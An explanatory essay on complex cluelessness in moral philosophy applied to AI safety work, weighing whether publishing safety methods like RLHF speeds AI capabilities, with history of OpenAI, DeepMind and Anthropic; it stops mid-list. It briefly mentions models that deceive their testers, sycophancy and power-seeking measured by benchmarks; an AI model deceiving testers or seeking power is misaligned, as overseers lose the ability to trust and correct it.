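# Complex cluelessness about the indirect effects of AI safety work

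## What it means to be clueless about consequences

In moral philosophy, someone is clueless when they must choose between acts without knowing which would have the better consequences overall. Philosophers have mostly discussed cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right. But it is a problem for any plausible moral theory, since all of them give consequences some weight. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form, which she thinks is harmless, from a complex form, which she thinks may not be. The complex form matters to people who work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing great harm, because much of their work is meant to do good indirectly and might also do harm in other indirect ways.

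Suppose a team at an AI company has found a way to train language models to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and follow ordinary instructions more faithfully. The team wanted the method for safety, but it also makes the models nicer to use, so the company's products will sell better. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train ChatGPT, also made models both safer and nicer to use.) The team can publish the method or keep it secret.

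If publishing helps, it will probably help as a diffuse contribution, which is safety work that helps through many small effects on people, methods, norms or institutions rather than by preventing one identifiable failure. The project's capability spillover is the part of its effect that makes AI systems more powerful, useful or profitable. The counterfactual effect of publishing is the difference between what happens if the team publishes and what happens if it doesn't. If another company would have released the same method three months later, the team's paper only gives the world the method three months earlier.

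Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that only the act someone performs has actual consequences, so every comparison depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. He doubts that there is any such fact at the level of detail the comparison needs. If the world contains real chance, no fact settles how a coin would have landed in a history that never took place. If it doesn't, "if you had gone to the pub" still leaves open whether you would have walked in at one millisecond or the next, and the later course of history may depend on that. One fix he considers is to compare probabilities. Expected value, the usual tool for choices like the team's, does this by weighting the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding up the results. The sign of publishing is positive if its expected value is higher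 than that of keeping quiet, and negative if it is lower.

### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman published the best-known version of the cluelessness objection in his 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Shiller quotes the paper's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone but a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, Richard's decision to spare her was a catastrophe that he could not have foreseen.

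The argument needs only ordinary family trees, though Hitler makes the story vivid. Changing whether one person exists changes, on average, the existence of at least two people in the next generation, then four, then eight. Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree, traced back to Angie's time, has on the order of 2 to the power of 100 places, vastly more than there were people to fill them. Most people of that era with any descendants in the twentieth century would therefore have had Hitler as one of them.

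Acts much smaller than a massacre can also change who is born. A few thousand engineers will spend part of an evening reading the AI team's paper instead of doing something else. Some of them were going to conceive a child that week, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which sperm reaches the egg. Everything those children and their descendants do is then among the consequences of publishing the paper.

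Lenman infers that the foreseeable consequences of most acts are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. A 2009 course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, presents an argument against consequentialism based on this claim. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and nobody can tell which act that is, then nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people can tell this, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

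### Why remote effects neither fade nor cancel

Greaves argues against the natural view that an act's remote effects fade with time. G. E. Moore hesitantly suggested this view in 1903, and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. In Greaves's example, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time and delay or hurry other people, and before long a different child is born. The difference between what that child does in a lifetime and what the other child would have done is almost certainly larger than the good done by helping one person cross the road. The number of changed identities also grows with each generation.

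Lasting good and bad effects do not cancel, contrary to another reply, and the theory of random walks explains why. Suppose each remote effect is a step of +1 (better) or −1 (worse), with equal probability and independent of the others, and call the sum of n steps Sₙ. The average of Sₙ is zero, but the average of Sₙ² is n, because each squared step contributes 1 and the products of different steps average to zero. The typical distance from zero therefore grows as √n. For large n, the expected distance is about 0.8 × √n, which is about 8 after a hundred steps and about 800 after a million.

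A comparison between two acts depends on the total effect, which keeps growing as steps are added. The average effect per step does shrink (800 is tiny beside a million), which is why cancellation sounds right. Treating the steps as equal and independent is a simplification. The things one person does in a lifetime are hardly independent of one another, and if they tend to push in the same direction, the total ends up even further from zero. Greaves therefore concedes to Lenman that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act's actual outcome will be better than another's.

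Shiller resists even that, assuming that many events are truly random. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and shuffles fairly, each card is as likely to be drawn as it would have been anyway. If chance events in the generations between Richard and Hitler had the same effect as a shuffle, sparing Angie may have made Hitler himself more probable without making somebody just like him more probable. The argument assumes that the futures an act leaves open look like a random sample of all the futures that were open before it. That seems reasonable for the engineers' bedtimes, but much less plausible for an act that pushes events in some direction, as releasing a method that improves everybody's products seems to do.

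### Indifference between mirror images

Greaves replies that we should judge choices by their expected value at the time of choosing, and that remote effects like those in the bedtime example do not affect that value, even if they are large.

Suppose the team's choice to publish or keep quiet might affect whether the twenty-second century has an extra murderous dictator. Let p be the team's credence (its degree of belief) that publishing would lead to the dictator and keeping quiet would not, and let q be its credence in the reverse. These possibilities add (p − q) × (the value of the century with the dictator minus its value without) to the expected value of publishing. For every story in which publishing leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which keeping quiet does. So p equals q, and the contribution is zero no matter how bad the dictator would be.

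Setting p equal to q requires some principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, as do many others, because its general form leads to contradictions. Greaves gives the example of a book about to come off a shelf. The book is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. But the book could also be any of n colours, so the principle also gives red a probability of 1/n.

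The problem is harder to dismiss for continuous quantities, where both ways of measuring can be perfectly natural, than for colours, where one can say that neither way of dividing them up is. Suppose someone knows only that the computing power going into AI doubles at a steady rate of between one and two times a year. If they spread their belief evenly over the rate, the chance of more than 1.5 doublings a year is one half. If they spread it evenly over the doubling time, which runs from six to twelve months, the chance of the same thing (a doubling time under eight months) is one third.

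Greaves thinks this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides ought to give heads a probability of one half. Doctors and patients who trust the statistics of medical trials rely on similar reasoning whenever the analysis starts from a flat prior, one that favours no hypothesis in advance. She admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly which restricted principle is true, but thinks it plainly covers the mirror-image stories. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, reached a similar but less optimistic conclusion, that nobody can defend the principle independently but practical rationality cannot do without it.

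A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, tries to answer the sceptic without any principle of indifference. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life until the sceptic shows that saving the child raises the risk of a future Hitler. It also rejects the "drop in the ocean" objection, because the value of the foreseeable effects does not depend on how large the other effects are. The second point seems right, but Greaves has the stronger position on the first. A person who was 90% confident, for no reason, that publishing leads to the dictator would be making a mistake, and explaining that mistake requires something like a principle of indifference.

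### When the reasons do not mirror each other

Some choices have no such symmetry. Greaves describes them with three conditions, for any two acts A and B:

1. There are some reasons to expect that A's unforeseeable consequences will tend, in a systematic way, to be a good deal better than B's.
2. There are some reasons to expect the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the one set of reasons against the other.

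Together these make up complex cluelessness. Greaves's own example comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. Many of them pay for bednets against malaria. In slides on the same argument, she puts the cost of saving one young child's life at about $3,000, or $50 per year of healthy life. But children who survive also make the population larger, at least at first. They later have children of their own, and falling child mortality changes how many children other parents choose to have. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The combined side effects are almost sure to outweigh the sixty-odd years of life that the charity evaluators counted, and we don't know whether they are good or bad overall.

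The AI team is in the same position. Some reasons suggest that publication will do good. Other companies can copy the method, and then their models will refuse dangerous requests too. Students will learn it, and some of them will go on to safety work. Regulators will have proof that a stricter standard is achievable. These reasons are "systematic" in the sense of the first condition because one would expect such effects whenever a team publishes a useful method, without assuming an unlikely chain of events.

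The second condition holds because the same paper helps the same companies make better products. Better products attract customers and investors, competitors hurry to catch up, and more powerful systems may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. In a similar example from *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025), people who try to make AI safe by staying ahead of less careful rivals could speed up the arrival of advanced AI, so that it comes before there is agreement on how to keep it from going badly wrong.

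As for the third condition, the team would need to know how many companies that would not otherwise have found the method will adopt it, by how many months the better products shorten the timetable, and how much a month matters for safety. These questions are so different that answering one does little to answer the others, and there is no record of averted AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

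Bednets are easier in this respect. Friederich reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell looked into several ways giving out nets might backfire, such as insecticide resistance, damage to local net markets and the loss of skilled workers to the programme, and judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefit. He contrasts this with research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which is meant to limit warming but may weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Even a small trial could have that effect, so testing for the harm could cause it. Publishing an AI method is closer to the sunlight case, since nobody can take the method back and watch the field develop without it. The nets' direct benefit is also well measured, and the doubt is all about their knock-on effects, whereas much of the intended benefit of the team's paper is itself a knock-on effect.

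"Unforeseeable" is a slightly misleading word for these effects. The team can foresee that competitors might react, but not, with any confidence, how strongly or whether the reaction will outweigh the good the paper does. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because publishing might improve rivals' products and there is no matching story in which keeping quiet improves them just as much. An even split between "publishing helps" and "publishing harms" would be a guess. As Greaves remarks, no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial every time the arguments are inconclusive.

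### Where the simple cases end

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that supposedly simple cases of cluelessness turn out to be complex on closer inspection. An old lady who is helped across the road may tell her grandchildren about the stranger's kindness. Children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable, and some may become effective altruists and buy bednets, which Greaves herself treats as a complex case. There is no equally plausible story in which leaving the lady at the kerb has these results.

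Friederich similarly observes that whoever helps the lady is more likely than before to befriend her, or to fall in love with her son, so the probabilities on the two sides cannot be exactly equal. He concludes that exact symmetry is too strict a test for simple cluelessness. He instead counts cluelessness as simple when there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

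Exact symmetry makes the size of the stakes irrelevant because p − q is zero. Approximate symmetry is more realistic, but a tiny gap between p and q, multiplied by an enormous difference in value, could still outweigh the good of helping someone across a road. The argument then depends on what "substantially" means.

Friederich supports the line between simple and complex cluelessness with a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is insensitive if it would survive many changes in circumstances, like the link between a switch and a lamp. It is sensitive if a small change would break it, like the link between helping the old lady and the birth of a particular child years later. Simple cluelessness typically concerns sensitive links and complex cluelessness insensitive ones, because people can have definite reasons to expect an effect only if the link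 is fairly insensitive. Friederich grants that the difference is a matter of degree and that there are exceptions. A traveller at an unmarked fork who has no clue which road leads to her boat is in a simple case, even though the link between road and boat is highly insensitive. Sensitivity can therefore help identify simple cases but cannot define them.

Yim's argument shows that purely simple choices are rare, but it is a weaker objection if the distinction applies to effects rather than whole choices. In the team's decision, the effects on the engineers' bedtimes can be ignored because they are symmetric, while the improved products still have to be considered.

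Greaves herself points out that her three conditions also fit decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a career and giving up caffeine, and most people make such decisions without feeling lost. She concludes that either would-be donors' unease is excessive or the conditions don't capture its source.

### Unsure, zero and unsigned

A team can be uncertain how publication will turn out without being in a state of complex cluelessness. Suppose publishing is worth +10, in arbitrary units, if it helps and −5 if it harms, and keeping quiet is worth 0. Whether the team is clueless in this sense then depends on what it can say about the chance that publishing helps.

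| State of the estimate | Chance that publishing helps | Expected value | After adding a sure benefit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the outcome, positive expected value | 60% | +4 | +4.1, still positive |
| Expected value of zero | one third | 0 | +0.1, now positive |
| Unsigned | anywhere from 20% to 60% | −2 to +4 | −1.9 to +4.1, still unsigned |

A team in the top row has a 40% chance of doing harm and still has good reason to publish. Most sensible risks are like this. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) notes that some people suspect cluelessness is just this kind of wide spread of possible results, and he tries to convince them that it involves something more.

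The team might assign its paper an expected value of zero because it knows the paper will change nothing, or because it thinks enormous good and enormous harm are exactly balanced. Lenman called it sophistry to treat these cases alike. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* replies that they differ in how one ought to feel and in how much one should want to learn more, but not in which act to choose. In both cases the options tie, and a tie is easy to deal with. Greaves brings up Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that starved between two equally good bales of hay, but people who know that two options are equally good just pick one.

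An estimate is unsigned when the evidence does not support calling it positive, negative or exactly zero. Adding any small bonus breaks a tie but leaves an unsigned estimate unsigned, as the last column of the table shows. So "we can't tell whether publishing is good or bad" does not mean "publishing is neutral", and a team that confuses the two will let minor considerations, such as the pleasure of seeing its work in print, decide whether it publishes.

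Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is ever in the bottom row. The range in the table represents imprecise credences, which are beliefs that no single probability captures. It covers only the outcomes that the team has thought of. An orthodox Bayesian, who holds that a rational person has one definite probability for everything, would tell the team to settle on a number. Greaves allows that this may be correct. On that view, though, a team that settles on 40% gets an expected value of +1 and should publish, while a colleague with the same evidence who settles on 30% gets −0.5 and should not.

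## How safety work can change AI risk indirectly, for better or worse

A team that can't decide whether its paper has a 30% or a 40% chance of helping could start by asking how others might use the work once it is published. That use could lower the risk from AI or raise it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published a few months before the release of ChatGPT, describes both possibilities. It addresses researchers who want to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of anything that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

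### Diffuse factors

Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on hazard analysis, the study of how accidents happen in dangerous systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. Older methods traced an accident back through a chain of events to one root cause, which leaves out feedback loops and causes that only do damage in combination. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore think it is a mistake to demand that every safety project name the failure it will prevent. A project can also work on the conditions that make failures likely, including developers' attitudes to safety, the cost of safety features, the safety team's funding, the field's incentives, and pressure from competitors.

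Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, software that detects when a model receives unfamiliar input or starts to behave strangely. Nobody can identify the specific catastrophe that a better detector will avert, but if detectors are cheap and reliable, companies are more likely to install them, operators see fewer false alarms, and legislators have something concrete to require after a crisis. Starting early also helps. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

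The same argument applies to indirect harms. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list includes competitive pressure, which a safety project can increase without causing any particular accident. A researcher who claims credit for diffuse benefits can't dismiss diffuse harms just because nobody can trace them.

### What a project produces and who uses it

Most of the things a safety project produces can be used in ways that lower risk and in ways that raise it.

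| What the project produces | Use that lowers risk | Use that raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | They join safety teams and outside evaluators | They help AI companies build stronger models |
| Methods and ideas | Other developers make their models safer | Developers sell better products or borrow the idea for new designs |
| Evidence about what models can do | Executives and officials hold back dangerous systems | Competitors learn what is possible and hurry |
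| Safety staff and norms inside a company | Staff object to bad decisions | Outsiders assume that someone has the risks in hand |
| Credibility with governments | Officials write good rules | Officials decide that their country must get there first |

**People.** Geoffrey Irving did safety research at OpenAI and then moved to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which then had little interest in language models. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes what followed, based partly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* and partly on Richard Ngo's memories of working at both companies. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to do better, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later worked on AI safety for the British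 government. He has written that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day".

A safety method does good when it is adopted by a developer who would otherwise have gone without it. Developers are more willing to adopt a method that sacrifices little performance, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to reduce that sacrifice. If a method actually improves the product, developers adopt it without persuasion, as they did with RLHF. The same property can therefore make a method both more likely to be adopted and more commercially valuable.

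Some researchers have tried to avoid this by keeping ideas to themselves. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 the group realised language models would do better if they could write out their thinking, and published nothing about it. The group got no credit for that, and had trouble raising money and keeping people. Another commenter had urged EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model reason in steps. The commenter is now unsure that the silence made any difference.

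**Evidence of danger.** If researchers show that a model deceives its testers, its maker may delay the release. How much this helps depends on what the maker would have noticed anyway. The researcher Wei Dai distinguishes "legible" safety problems, which executives and officials can easily see, from "illegible" ones, which they can't. One of Ngo's commenters uses this distinction to argue that companies have their own reasons to fix legible problems, so fixing them early mostly makes the next model arrive sooner. Another replies that a problem can be clear enough for a company to fix but not clear enough to make the world pause AI development until it is fixed. Both can be right, in which case the most useful evidence is about problems that companies would otherwise have missed.

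In a reply to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff says that in 2018 the company coached researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. After months of internal lobbying and the arrival of senior people who took the subject seriously, staff could discuss it more openly. This is first-hand testimony that safety staff can change what a company lets people say, but it doesn't show that the company built anything differently as a result.

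The opposite worry is that safety staff make a company look safer than it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this in 2022 and thought it was mostly a problem for the future, because many companies then had no credible safety effort. A current test is the appointment of Paul Christiano, an inventor of RLHF, to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

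One critic replied that the appointment amounts to a promise not to speak honestly about AI companies. Others asked about the agreement OpenAI used to have departing employees sign, which barred them from disparaging the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had not addressed this publicly before. The worry about silence therefore has some basis, but he has also told the public that there is a 15% chance of disaster within three years, which is not a very reassuring message.

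**Governments.** Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Milton Friedman's observation that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around, and officials are more likely to pick up ideas from people who know the technology. But they may not pick up the ideas that safety researchers intended. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team at OpenAI and then wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay urging the United States to extend its lead through a government-run project. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a companion to Ngo's essay, lists strategies likely to repeat old mistakes, including persuading the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously.

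A single project usually does several of these things at once, as the team's training method would. Suppose n companies adopt the method, and each adoption lowers risk by an amount a but also raises it by an amount b through stronger competition. The net reduction in risk is n × (a − b). Citations and downloads are evidence about n, which is by far the easiest of the three to measure. But a larger n only magnifies the effect, whether good or bad, so a team can prove that its work was influential and still not know whether it lowered risk.

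### Measuring the spillover

Research that raises a model's score on a safety test may also make the model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this capability spillover a "capabilities externality". They don't regard it as harm in itself, since a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if something goes wrong. They ask researchers to measure the effects on both safety and capabilities, report the balance between them, and, if they want to be especially careful, choose methods with hardly any spillover. Anomaly detection meets this stricter standard because some techniques improve it without making image classifiers more accurate, even though more accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better.

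Their test covers only a method's effects on a model. A technique that left the model's accuracy unchanged would get full marks even if it led a thousand engineers to join an AI company.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied the idea to the safety tests themselves. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the direction along which the models differ most, the first principal component PC₁, and gave model i the capability score (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71% of the variation between chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and computed how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability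 ranking, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

| Test (a higher score means safer) | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
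| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventures | about −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so the first four safety tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the last two tests.

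The choice of measure can matter more than the property it is meant to capture. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that a direct measure of calibration error had only a 20% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term for how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and this second term dominates across models.

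These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what any one technique does. Taller people tend to weigh more, but a diet changes weight without changing height. Similarly, a method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, and a method aimed at sycophancy could also make a model much more capable. The correlations do show that on some popular tests a better score is poor evidence of safety work, because scale alone would have produced it.

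Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on a public leaderboard. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Models with more general knowledge in a language were somewhat harder to attack in it (a correlation of −0.47 between knowledge and successful attacks), but the correlation fell to −0.03 once the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. Knowledge alone therefore does not explain the pattern, and something else about particular models and languages matters. Removing the model averages also removes most of what Ren and colleagues were measuring, so this result is compatible with theirs.

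Small samples are another reason for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found that one measure's correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when more models were included. On one test, a rule that always gave the same verdict outscored five models.

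"Safety" may also not be a single thing that one can weigh against capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 tests rank models. Tests of the same capability mostly rank models similarly, but tests that share a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often don't, and some pairs have correlations near or below zero. The tests may still be good, since each label may cover several different properties. But researchers who report a better balance between safety and capability still have to say which safety properties they measured.

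### Building stronger models in order to study them

None of these tests can show how a project affects the wider field, where the largest harms are claimed to occur. The evidence about those effects is historical.

Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to the objection that some safety problems can't be studied until more capable models exist. They say that plenty of neglected problems don't need such models, and that safety researchers can leave building them to others. Some years earlier, OpenAI took the opposite approach. Dario Amodei, then a leader of its safety research, pushed to scale up GPT-1 into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 graphics processors. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told Mallaby that his group decided to make its models stronger after struggling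 to get them to follow instructions.

By the participants' own account, then, safety was one motive for the scaling. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The scaling also helped research, since nobody could have studied how large language models respond to human feedback without having one. Mallaby calls the scaling the starting gun of a destabilising race and says that Amodei, Irving and Christiano supported it, though Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

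How much difference the push made is harder to say. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its rich founders and Sam Altman's skill at raising money, could have set off a race on this scale. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling price of computing power, which would have led someone to build large language models anyway. DeepMind's record partly supports Hao. DeepMind had the money and the staff, but its leaders expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds, and it took someone from OpenAI to change their minds. But one of Ngo's commenters points out that Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia were also working on AI. Another estimates that the safety community sped up AI by two to four years in total at most, but doesn't explain the estimate. The case that scaling GPT sped up AI progress seems fairly strong, but any particular number of years is a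 guess.

In their scaling-laws paper of January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase. This made progress predictable, which helped anyone trying to foresee dangerous AI. Publishing the result also showed every competitor that they could get better models by spending money on larger ones. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academics that human-level AI was plausible, and isn't sure what to conclude from that.

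Ngo first cited the paper as proof that Amodei would publish even a result that would obviously speed up AI development. He retracted the claim after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. The paper is also weaker evidence about harm than GPT-3, which OpenAI released later the same year. Anyone who sped up their AI work after that had seen both, and a working model is at least as persuasive as a graph.

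### Money and talent for AI companies

Safety-minded donors and investors have also supported AI companies directly. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, spread over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how the company handled safety. But the grant also gave OpenAI money and the endorsement of people who worried about AI. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but much less arrived as donations, so $30 million was not trivial at the time, though it was small next to the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have built its models later without the grant, or less safely without Karnofsky on the board.

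Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that would do safety research on the most advanced models and push competitors to match its standards. Hendrycks and Mazeika were sceptical of such plans. They thought it highly dubious that a well-meaning team could count on keeping a large lead, and saw no reason to think racing would achieve more than putting the same resources into safety research.

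Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. Amodei has said that the company had a usable version but held it back for fear of speeding up the AI race. But two of Ngo's commenters think the world might have been better off if Anthropic had released first, because it would now have the customers and political influence that went to OpenAI.

The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, has answered critics who ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He mainly argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price. He also gives more to AI safety when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the shares pay off.

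If that is right, Tallinn's money changed little at Anthropic, and the investment mainly affects how much he can give away. The argument is good for money, which is easy to replace, but weaker for the approval his investment signalled. Tallinn says that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest partly because he didn't want to signal approval or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair if one chooses as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He writes that uncertainty about whether something does good or harm "sucks" and often comes up when his grantmaking fund debates what to support.

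### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Other people can build on its findings, so it can have indirect effects too, even though it might seem safer than founding a company. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small mechanisms that let a transformer (the standard design for language models) continue a pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict B after the next A.

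In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, published later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this behaviour to test state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to fix the weakness. Mamba, a later architecture, builds on H3.

In this case, the designers' own paper documents the path from a safety lab's finding to a new design, which is not true of most alleged spillovers. The counterfactual effect is still probably small, because Fu and colleagues also used an older test, associative recall, that exposes much the same weakness.

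### Ngo's case against the field

Ngo treats most of this history as a single pattern, which he calls "pragmatic alignment". He argues that over the past decade, people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) came to justify projects by their likely marginal effects, and were too polite or too frightened to accuse powerful colleagues of arguing in bad faith. Because it is so hard to check what would have happened otherwise, anyone who wanted to build stronger models could find a safety reason for doing so. Many said that someone else would build them anyway, but that someone was often another alignment researcher saying the same thing. Ngo calls the habit of bringing about the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization".

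At OpenAI, according to Ngo, work on RLHF and on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, contributed to ChatGPT. At DeepMind, Shane Legg, a co-founder who had long warned about advanced AI, set up both a safety team and a team to build general intelligence, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". After Gopher, Irving led development of Sparrow, a chat model trained with RLHF that Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. Some people argued at the time that language models were a safer path than DeepMind's usual reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Ngo doubts they meant it, because researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models.

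In its first paper, Anthropic proposed training an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the researchers were building a more capable product to have something to align. Over time, he says, "helpful" came to include capability research, and "harmless" protecting the brand and policing opinions. He expects that Anthropic's current effort to automate alignment research will speed up AI research in general.

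The essay is well informed about who worked on what. It is less reliable on motives, where Ngo often depends on memory or on what he has heard. Motives also don't determine whether the work increased or reduced risk. For example, GPT-3's effect on risk is the same whether or not Amodei was sincere about why he built it.

Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he says he can't do reliably. He is confident only that great power should not be entrusted to people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, or to communities that fail to hold them to account.

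Some commenters found this evasive, since it is hard to say that people made things worse without estimating how much harm they did. One of them suggested that researchers may have failed at their narrower aim of advancing alignment faster than capability, even if it is unclear whether they raised the overall risk. This narrower charge is easier to support, but it still depends on how much alignment research would have happened without them.

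Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), replied at length. He accepts that he chooses projects much as Christiano did, and that he should stop if that approach made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that it did. He thinks almost any progress on alignment will make AI products more valuable, because many of their most visible faults are failures of alignment. He therefore considers pointing out this effect "far from decisive".

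Marks also thinks Ngo leaves out the benefits. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in language people can read, and they are somewhat useful for safety research. Ngo answers that many things have gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that nobody can reliably judge the counterfactuals needed to work out what the research contributed. Marks would like an argument that doesn't depend on those counterfactuals, but doesn't see one.

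## RLHF and ChatGPT: how much a safety technique sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one piece of safety research whose counterfactual effects people on both sides have at least tried to estimate. It trains a model towards outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI adapted it to language models, OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into AI. How much RLHF sped up AI depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without it, and on how soon somebody else would have developed the technique.

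### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more ideas for stories. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes this example and describes how InstructGPT was trained.

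They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. RLHF proper came next:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT).
2. A contractor ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs, so nine answers give 36.
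3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the rankings.
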